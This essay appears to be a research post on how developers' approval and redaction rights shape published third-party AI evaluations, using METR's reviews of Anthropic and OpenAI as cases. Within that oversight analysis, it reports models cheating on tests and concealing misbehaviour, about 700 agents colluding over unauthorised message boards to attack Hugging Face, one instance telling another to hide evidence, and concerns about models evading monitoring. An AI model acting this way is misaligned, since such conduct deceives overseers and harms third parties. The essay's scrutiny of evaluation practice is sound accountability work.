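Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees thought the model met the threshold. Five of them had first given answers that implied more risk than that, and Anthropic followed up with those five before reporting the result. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR suspected that the follow-ups could have biased the results, since employees may feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard.

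METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion from that evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any reports since release that the model had automated a key field of research.

According to the appendix, Anthropic reviewed the drafts before publication under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. METR calls this "editorial control" but says its main purpose was to redact sensitive information, which is narrower than a final say over the conclusions. METR was allowed to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and Anthropic had not. Anthropic also held a general veto over publication. The same terms had applied to the March review, and in both cases METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to allow only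 redactions.

Anthropic also agreed to let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, which made the veto weaker than it looks. If Anthropic had blocked publication, METR could still have told people that the review existed, and readers could have drawn their own conclusions from its absence.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27. METR's *Updates* dates the publication to May 8. METR treated the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue in the original version but left it out of the updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the mistake. METR published both versions, so readers can see why it removed the criticism.

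The May review is good evidence that a developer with a veto doesn't always use it against criticism. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do with an alarming report, because METR had agreed that the risk was very low and customers had been using the model for months. Anthropic would have gained little by blocking the review, and people might well have noticed.

### The report that no single company could stop

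METR's Frontier Risk Report, also published in May 2026, came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they had supplied.

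The companies' main influence came earlier, when they decided what METR could disclose. They could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, and that the companies had removed a number of interesting details supporting its key claims without the report noting their removal. Readers therefore have METR's assurance that the report notes any important redaction, but they don't know how much supporting detail the companies removed.

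### What OpenAI agreed to and what it had a right to do

A month later, METR returned to the older terms, under which OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and would not judge conclusions about safety. METR said it had not changed any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and it had said nearly the same about Anthropic's review in October 2025. But it also said that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

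An understanding like this works as long as both sides want it to. The people who agreed to it may leave or be overruled. It is least dependable when a finding is very damaging, because the company may then decide to rely on the contract instead. In METR's experience, OpenAI kept to it for this report, whose main conclusion was favourable to the company.

METR also had the least legal freedom to publish the findings that most needed inside access. It could freely publish anything that depended only on information that was public by then, which would include tests it could repeat on the released model. But OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company and shared further test scores, and METR used those scores in judging that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion that relied on such material if the material was still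 secret.

The report that OpenAI approved contains some unflattering results. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. It also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour.

The cheating was common enough to spoil METR's main measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated:

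| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR wrote that none of these figures was a robust measurement. A developer that used its approval to get a flattering report would probably not have approved all of this, so the report is some evidence that OpenAI does not block or rewrite everything embarrassing.

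But OpenAI had reasons to allow it. Users of the released model could have discovered the cheating themselves, and hiding it would then have looked worse than admitting it. METR also found some reassurance in the bad behaviour, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect and report fairly open misconduct, it would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. And METR concluded that the model didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have approved a report with the opposite conclusion.

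### What evaluators leave out of their own drafts

A list of redactions can cover only what was in the draft the developer received. Suppose an evaluator finds ten problems, leaves three out of the draft to avoid a quarrel, and removes one more at the developer's request. A complete list of redactions would have one entry. Readers would not learn about the other three problems, and the developer may not know that it influenced the evaluator to omit them.

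METR wrote in its Frontier Risk Report that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

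A commenter on METR's post took this to mean that METR had held back the claims "to preserve working relationships". That goes a little further than METR did, since any careful author would drop a shaky and irrelevant claim. But the comment isn't unfair, because METR made the admission in a paragraph about its relationships with companies. METR didn't address the main issue, which is whether it would have been as quick to drop an equally shaky claim that made a company look good.

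Readers may have lost more information because METR avoided comparing the companies. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. This is a serious finding about the industry, but a regulator would learn much less from it about which of the four companies ran the greatest risk. Each company also had less reason to object than if METR had ranked them.

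METR was even franker in August 2026, after OpenAI asked for help understanding how its agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but agreed from the start that the three visitors could describe the scope and terms of their work.

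METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses several effects of OpenAI's review. METR's private report to OpenAI had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers who see only a paraphrase have to trust that METR understood the agent correctly. METR also made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback beyond redactions. Two months earlier, METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change the tone of the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

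METR said it was aware during its investigation that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive claims.

This kind of restraint has some justification. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access, and the public would know less about the incident if it hadn't. If companies that cooperate fare worse than those that refuse, fewer will cooperate. But this argument sets no limit on how much evaluators should hold back. It applies to every voluntary evaluation, and it gets stronger as the findings get worse, because the worst findings are the most likely to deter other companies.

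OpenAI's involvement also improved the investigation. The original plan was for two days on site. METR raised questions about the data in its first report to OpenAI and noted gaps in its second. OpenAI invited the team back after each report and eventually provided a fuller set of transcripts. The published findings are unfavorable to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

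METR's admissions are also some evidence of its honesty, since outsiders could not have discovered most of what it admitted. Other evaluators may hold back as much or more without mentioning it.

### Weaker powers and heavier redactions

Anthropic still had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues that METR published on October 20, 2026. When METR published two more assessments of Anthropic on November 5, the terms it disclosed included a right for Anthropic to redact but no veto. This was close to the arrangement METR had said in March that it wanted. METR could also disclose whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

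Anthropic had redacted nothing in May or October, but this time it removed most of METR's key evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

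This is probably because METR had seen much more. An evaluator that works mainly from a document the company has already prepared for publication has little confidential information to reveal, while one with deep access to internal data will include a lot of it in its draft. The amount a developer redacts is therefore a poor guide to how much it is trying to hide, and a report may have no redactions because the evaluator learned little.

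Heavy redaction can do harm even when the developer has good reasons for it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. Other experts might interpret such ambiguous evidence differently, but they would need to see it first.

METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains perhaps the most awkward finding for Anthropic in any of these reviews. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is more serious than a complaint about survey design because a company's safety commitments can depend on such thresholds. The terms of the review let Anthropic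 redact information but gave it no stated veto, so the finding's publication doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with one.

### Reports that nobody outside has seen

All of these cases come from reports that METR published. In most of them the developer could have stopped publication, so the sample favours reports that developers found acceptable. The cases show that OpenAI and Anthropic have tolerated some embarrassing findings, but not how often they or any other company has refused to allow publication.

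Gaps in METR's list of evaluations don't show what developers' reviews have changed either. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* names xAI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies that have given METR access to models and free use of them, but it lists no evaluation report on an xAI model. There may be an innocent reason, since METR also uses such access for research and engineering, but the list alone can't show whether there is.

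The record is more informative where the agreement let METR announce its work in advance. METR was free to say that its March and May 2026 reviews of Anthropic were under way, so it could have drawn attention to either review if it was never published. The terms METR has published for its GPT-5, gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol reports do not mention this freedom.

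## Whether published caveats let readers correct for the review

Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from caveats that METR published with its reports. If readers could use the caveats to work out how far a review had shifted a report, they could correct for it, and the developer's powers would matter much less.

### Two kinds of caveat

METR opened its 2025 report on GPT-5 with a note on independence, which said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR added that this was not true of any other report then on its website. That statement also helped readers of the older reports, who could take the lack of a note to mean that no developer had this power over the text.

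METR put a similar note at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report in June 2026. In a footnote, it described OpenAI's legal right to block some conclusions and warned that "this evaluation shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

An evaluator uses a redaction statement to say whether it thinks the removed material mattered. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident begins with one. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

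METR explains on the report's fourth page that it and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. The statement at the top covers only important removals that they could not agree how to describe, so OpenAI may have removed other important material that METR flagged in the text. For example, a footnote to a remark about the length of the agents' transcripts mentions that OpenAI removed "some quantitative detail". Readers cannot work out the missing figure from that footnote.

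A redaction statement also doesn't cover the other ways a developer can influence a report. OpenAI's feedback led METR to change the report's emphasis and tone, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover. METR could truthfully publish the same statement however much those edits and limits affected the report.

The gap can be wider when the evaluator reviews the developer's own report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it did not publish, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

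### Reaching readers and giving them a number

A caveat is useful only if it reaches the reader, it shows how large the distortion could be, and the developer cannot tamper with it.

News coverage can misreport caveats. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which appeared the day the report came out, called METR and Redwood independent research firms and mentioned one limit, that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Those dates were slightly wrong. According to METR, OpenAI had set the scope at June 26 to July 13, though almost all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

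In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI promised readers "an independent report" from METR and Redwood. OpenAI didn't invent the label, since METR used the same word in its title, but a reader who stopped there would not learn the terms under which the report was produced.

A caveat in the first line of a report is more likely to be kept when others excerpt it. When the blog beSpacific reposted the opening of METR's report, the repost began with the redaction statement. Details published elsewhere are easier to miss. For example, Sato used a forum reply to list the kinds of material removed from the GPT-5 report, and few readers of the report would look there.

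Even readers who see the caveat rarely learn how much to adjust. In the invented example with 1,000 models, the probability that a model was safe after a reassuring report fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the developer softened half of the alarming findings. Readers can't tell from a note that the developer had a right of approval whether it softened half, a few or none. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR narrowed the possibilities by adding that the review had not changed its conclusions.

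METR came closer to quantifying the review's effect in August, when it disclosed that OpenAI had let it publish fewer than a third of the quotations in its private report. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the quoted evidence is missing, but not how much the missing passages matter.

### When the developer approves the caveat too

OpenAI had to approve the whole GPT-5.6 Sol post, including the footnote about OpenAI's power to block conclusions. A reader who distrusts the post because OpenAI approved it has the same reason to distrust the footnote. METR could vouch for the footnote in another note, but OpenAI would have to approve that note too, and any that followed it.

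This regress is less serious than it seems, because a developer can remove words from a report but can't make an honest evaluator sign a false statement. The footnote is a warning that OpenAI had some reason to remove. Since it appeared anyway, readers can believe it, as they can believe other bad news that survives a review. But when a report has no warning, readers can't tell whether the evaluator had nothing to warn them about or the developer took the warning out.

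A clean redaction statement is an assurance, and a developer would be glad to leave it in. Its value depends on whether the evaluator would have refused to sign it if the review had distorted the report. Take the reader in the invented example who thought the developer equally likely to soften half of the alarming findings or none, and who reached 0.89 after a reassuring report. Suppose the evaluator always publishes a clean statement when the developer softens nothing:

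| How often the evaluator would sign a clean statement if the developer softened findings | Probability that the model is safe, given a reassuring report and a clean statement |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.92 |
| Half the time | 0.90 |
| Always | 0.89 |

An evaluator that signs regardless gives the reader no information. One that signs in half the cases where it shouldn't gives only about a third as much information as a fully reliable evaluator. An evaluator can sign wrongly without lying, because what is "important to our conclusions" is a matter of opinion, as METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report.

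Defenders can reply that an evaluator can signal trouble even if the developer controls every word. The evaluator could include the same statement in every report and drop it when it is no longer true, or refuse to publish at all. Readers would notice the missing statement or report, and a developer that foresaw this would gain little by striking out the statement.

This could work, but only if the statement is so routine that readers would notice its absence. METR used almost the same wording in its May and August 2026 reports. In between, it opened the GPT-5.6 Sol report with a note on independence instead, and readers had no reason to take the change as a warning. METR also promises on its website to disclose any conflicts of interest it hasn't managed to mitigate, so omitting such a conflict would break a public commitment. But that promise covers METR's own conflicts, not what a developer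 has cut.

Readers would also have to react to a missing sentence, and the laboratory game that Jin and colleagues ran suggests that many people are too trusting when information is withheld. Refusing to publish is no more reliable as a signal, because only people who knew that a report was coming would notice. The evaluator would also give up the whole report, and perhaps its access to the next model, over one sentence.

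Agreeing on what the evaluator can disclose about the review before anyone knows the findings is more promising. OpenAI made such an agreement at the outset of the Hugging Face investigation, so it could not later stop METR from describing the scope and terms if the results were embarrassing. However, METR still had to describe the individual redactions in language that OpenAI accepted.

### Experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest

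Even if a caveat reaches readers intact, it may fail because they don't adjust enough or because publishing it changes how the adviser behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both possibilities in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using jars of coins.

In one experiment, 147 students each acted as an adviser or a listener. The listeners estimated how much money was in each of six jars and earned more for accurate estimates, but they saw each jar for only about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the listeners a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the listener's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. In half of the sessions with advisers who were paid more for high estimates, a notice in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed that incentive.

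The jars held $18.16 on average. These are the average results from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*:

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, listener not told | Adviser gains from high estimates, listener told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
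| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers inflated their suggestions. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for listeners discounting their advice, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows about the conflict of interest.

The effect on listeners is less clear. When they knew about the conflict, the gap between their estimates and the advice grew by about $2.50, which could have been chance (p = 0.11), while the advice rose by $4. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so the inflated advice pushed their average estimate almost exactly to the right answer. Even so, individual estimates were further from the truth, and listeners earned $1.25 a round instead of $1.59.

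Cain's dissertation reports a second experiment that dealt with some of these problems. It paired 261 people for four rounds each and asked them to value real houses near the campus, which had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Their average suggestion was about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a conflict but didn't disclose it, and $255,000 when they had one and disclosed it.

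In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated the main study from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. Sah found little or no effect on listeners, who were not clearly less accurate after a disclosure but did not clearly discount the advice more either. The disclosure therefore did little to protect them. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is stronger than the evidence that it leaves listeners worse off.

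Disclosure worked better in other experiments. In *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, Koch and Schmidt (2010) reproduced the original effect but found that it shrank or reversed once advisers had experience and reputations to protect. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners could punish bad advisers.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, objected that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt had given advisers a narrow range containing the true value, so a listener who later saw the answer could often tell that the adviser had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a listener who chose to impose penalties could be certain that bad advice would cost the adviser money. Real advisers can usually say they made an honest mistake, often truthfully. Cain was defending earlier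 work, but the objection fits what the experiments had in common.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) gave advisers both a reputation and deniability. Their 72 participants again worked with jars of coins. An adviser earned 75 cents whenever a listener chose to consult them and another 50 cents if the listener then picked jar A over jar B. Listeners rated advisers from one to five stars, and later listeners could see the average.

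Advisers showed no bias towards jar A when listeners didn't know about the bonus, but when listeners did know, advisers valued the same jar 52 cents higher if it was jar A than if it was jar B. This difference is unlikely to be chance by the simplest test (p = 0.01), but the evidence is weaker after accounting for each adviser's many estimates (p = 0.099). Listeners didn't correct for the bias. Given the same pair of estimates, those who knew about the bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the jar that paid the adviser.

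### From coin jars to technical reports

In these experiments, the person with the conflict of interest wrote the advice. With a vetted report, the developer gains from reassuring readers, but the evaluator does the writing. An unpaid evaluator such as METR has much less reason than a paid adviser to offset readers' suspicion by exaggerating. The other explanation applies more easily to vetted reports. An evaluator that has disclosed the developer's approval may feel freer to accept softer wording, and the developer may feel freer to ask for it, though none of these experiments tested this.

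Cain and Banker's point about deniability applies more to some parts of a vetted report than to others. If an evaluator misreports a score on a public set of tasks, somebody may catch it, as listeners did when the range of possible values was narrow. A judgment that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" is harder to check, like an estimate of the value of a jar that could hold anything from $10 to $30. Two honest evaluators could disagree about it, so it would be hard to show that the developer's review had pushed one of them towards the milder answer.

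Expert readers also have far more to work with than students who saw a jar for ten seconds. They can take their time, study the methods and compare the results with other tests. But a misleading figure can still influence experts. Cain's dissertation cites a 1987 study in which Northcraft and Neale changed the listed price of a house and found that professional estate agents' valuations moved with it, though agents are supposed to value a house on its location, size and condition.

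More explicit warnings may not help much either. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers up, told others that the person was trying to push them down, and gave the rest only a vague warning that the person might have had a motive. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the wording of the warning made no detectable difference.

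Readers of the Hugging Face report on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk post, noticed the caveats. One commenter on METR's post wrote that nobody could call the report independent "in any sense", since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. A curator of notable posts for the site also acknowledged the report's limits, but thought it much better than having only OpenAI's account. These two readers are self-selected, so they don't show how experts in general respond. But they drew very different conclusions from the same caveats about how much the report was worth, as one would expect when caveats don't indicate how large the problem is.

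### Which readers a caveat helps

Caveats are most useful to readers who can compare the report with another source. As Deck and Tracy note, Cain and colleagues found in 2011 that listeners discounted a conflicted adviser when they also heard from one who had no conflict. Robertson (2011, *Emory Law Journal*) found that an unbiased adviser improved lay people's decisions more than anything else did, and recommended subsidised or compulsory second opinions. A regulator who can demand the unredacted text, or a laboratory that can run its own tests on the released model, can use caveats to decide what to check, but someone who reads about the findings in a news story usually can't.

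Readers also have to work out which statements the review makes less trustworthy. Anyone who dismissed the whole Hugging Face report because OpenAI had reviewed it would also dismiss its most damaging findings, which OpenAI had no obvious reason to want published.

Readers can't use a caveat to recover what the developer removed or what the evaluator never put in its draft. If the developer blocks a report, the caveat isn't published either.

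## Which findings can be checked without relying on the developer

A developer's review of a report matters less when readers can check the findings. If an evaluator reports that a released model solves half of a set of public tasks, another laboratory can run the same tasks, so it hardly matters whether the developer read the draft. But reports reviewed by developers also contain findings that only the evaluator could have made and claims that the evaluator had to take from the developer.

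### Who can check what

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol has examples of each:

| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The model cheats on software tasks | Anyone with access to the released model |
| The model reasons about the tests it is taking | An evaluator that OpenAI allows to read the raw chain of thought |
| OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought and monitors its internal use of models extensively | OpenAI |

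An outsider could give GPT-5.6 Sol programming tasks and watch for the kinds of cheating METR described. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The outsider might find a different rate of cheating, since METR thinks prompts and the wording of tasks affect it. Because the model runs on OpenAI's computers, the outsider would also have to trust that OpenAI was still serving the version METR tested, which wouldn't be necessary if the weights could be downloaded.

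METR also had access to a "railfree" version of the model and to its raw reasoning. Readers can't repeat tests that relied on this access, so they have to trust METR's skill and honesty. They need to trust OpenAI much less, mainly to have supplied the model it said it did.

METR's evidence for the claims about training and monitoring came from OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire and the incidents OpenAI chose to share. METR worried that future models might look better behaved only because they had learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. It wrote that this concern was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because checking it requires deep access to internal systems.

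Even a claim about capabilities can depend partly on information from the developer. Cheating had made METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, so METR used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Outsiders could run their own tests once the model was public, but METR could not have repeated all of OpenAI's tests before then.

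METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied more heavily on the developer. Anthropic argued partly that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. One piece of evidence was an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance if algorithms had not improved. METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the estimate and received some details, but could not directly verify it. Anthropic then redacted the estimate from its public report, and METR agreed with the redaction. Readers therefore have to trust METR that the estimate supported the argument and Anthropic that it was accurate.

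For many other claims, METR also had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. METR could check the answers by interviewing employees, but it found interview candidates partly through an open call for volunteers on Anthropic's internal messaging system, and employees with something awkward to say may be less likely to volunteer.

A developer can also answer in good faith and be wrong. While developing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that one of these errors exposed the model's chain of thought to the training reward in about 8% of episodes. The same error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for a long time. If an evaluator had asked about such training during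 that time, Anthropic could have honestly denied it.

According to the post, someone at Anthropic who inspected 100 random training samples would probably have caught the error. The error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that 100 random episodes would include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. Both checks require the training records, which outsiders don't normally see.

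The practical damage may have been small. The post notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the chain of thought, and one commenter doubted that the reward in the affected tasks depended on it at all. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's August report, lists several more lapses, including agents that had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them. The public knows about these lapses because Anthropic disclosed them. If another developer reports no such errors, outsiders can't tell whether it made none, missed them or kept quiet.

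How much of a safety case outsiders can check depends on what the developer argues. In 2025 Anthropic argued partly that Opus 4 was too unreliable at long tasks to cause a catastrophe, and METR could compare this with its own measurements of the model. As models improve, that argument gets weaker, and developers will have to rely more on claims that a model has no dangerous goals, or that their monitoring would catch a model that had them. Most of the evidence for those claims is inside the company.

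*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels by how much they rely on what the company says. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

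### When a second opinion shares its evidence with the first

Developers usually publish their own safety assessment as well, so readers may see two reassuring reports on the same model. How much the external report adds depends on where its evidence came from.

In the invented example, a test gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose the developer and the evaluator each run such a test, report honestly and make their mistakes independently. Both results are reassuring for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of safe models and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of unsafe ones. The combined likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.09 = 9, so a reader who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of safety ends with 36 to 1, a probability of about 0.97.

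Now suppose the evaluator repeats the developer's conclusion 60% of the time, because it relies on the developer's data or assurances, and reaches its own conclusion the other 40%. If the developer's report is reassuring, the probability that the evaluator's report is reassuring too is:

- for a safe model, (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.96
- for an unsafe model, (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.72

The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.96/0.72 = 1.33, and the two reports together have a ratio of 3 × 1.33 = 4. The reader ends with odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.92 from the developer's report alone.

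Of the 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe, and the developer's test wrongly passes 60 of those. A fully independent evaluator would catch 42 of the 60, while the one that shares evidence would catch about 17.

Disagreement keeps its full value as evidence even when the evaluator relies partly on the developer. An evaluator that contradicts a reassuring developer must have reached its own conclusion. The probability of such a contradiction is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for a safe model and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for an unsafe one. The ratio of safe to unsafe is one seventh, the same as for an alarming result from a fully independent test. Readers therefore had little reason to discount METR's criticism that Anthropic's survey evidence was inadequate, even though METR relied on Anthropic for other information.

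Evaluators more often work from the same material as the developer than copy its conclusions outright, so one mistake can mislead both. If OpenAI had failed to get the best performance out of GPT-5.6 Sol in its own benchmark runs, the model's scores would have been too low, and METR could have underestimated the model for the same reason.

METR based its account of the Hugging Face attack on transcripts and messages that OpenAI collected, and OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its own report. A figure that appears in both may therefore come from a single measurement. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

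The teams' tools may also have led them to make the same errors. METR had only a few days to read over a thousand very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that submitting malicious code under an innocuous description was deceptive. METR did not catch any of them lying, but said it might not have noticed if they had lied.

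### How misreporting comes to light

Retesting a model after release may reveal that a vetted report is misleading, as happened with OpenAI's own claim about its o3 model. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. Models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, as Gülen reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025).

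The lower score on the retest did not show that the first score was false. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had used a pre-release version in December and that the problem set had changed since. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch as saying the set grew from 180 problems to 290. The retest corrected people's expectations of the product they could buy, but nobody could use it to check the December model's score. Evaluators often test unreleased versions too, so retests of their findings will have the same weakness.

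The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs its own reasoning test, helped explain the gap because it had also tested the pre-release o3. It confirmed that the public o3 was a different model, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Outsiders therefore didn't have to rely on OpenAI's word alone for the innocent explanation. But a second evaluator can do this for an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access.

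The chance of a leak depends on how many people know and what they have agreed to keep secret. If each person who knew about a misleading edit had an independent 2% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10% with five people and 64% with fifty. Many people might handle a false test result, but only two might know about a change of wording agreed between one evaluator and one company lawyer. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether employees have complained internally. When METR asked, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks, and METR had to take that answer on trust too.

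An incident can reveal behaviour that tests missed, and the victim may have records that the developer doesn't control. The incident also puts pressure on the developer to explain itself. METR's investigation after the attack on Hugging Face changed the public account considerably. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously thought one or two agents were responsible.

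METR could check some of what OpenAI gave it for that investigation. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. To see whether many transcripts were missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. This is a good test for accidental gaps but a weaker one for deliberate omission, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

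Several researchers told METR in August that the models involved in the incident had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from the incidents OpenAI had shared. It mentioned one model instance telling another to conceal evidence, but did not mention message boards. OpenAI may have told METR about them, or OpenAI's staff may not yet have seen their importance. Readers of the June report could not tell how complete OpenAI's list of incidents was.

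Regulators and courts can check more than any of these outsiders where the law lets them demand documents and testimony. They could compare an evaluator's first draft with the published version and read the developer's comments on the draft. However, they usually need a reason to investigate, and a lawsuit may take years. METR itself disclosed the edits to its reports described so far, and none of them came out through a court or a leak.

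### Why softened judgements and rare risks are hard to test

Retesting can show that a reported score is false, but it can't show that an evaluator softened the report's wording. If an evaluator changed "we are concerned" to "we see some room for improvement", no new test could show that the first wording was right. Somebody would need the draft or a witness to show that the developer's review caused the change. Brundage and colleagues note that it is rarely possible to tell from public information whether an evaluator softened or withheld negative findings.

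Selective reporting of true numbers is nearly as hard to expose. METR could have published only its 11-hour time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from its standard method of counting cheating as failure. Another laboratory using the same method might well have confirmed that estimate, but readers would not have learned that it rose above 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success, or that METR trusted neither figure.

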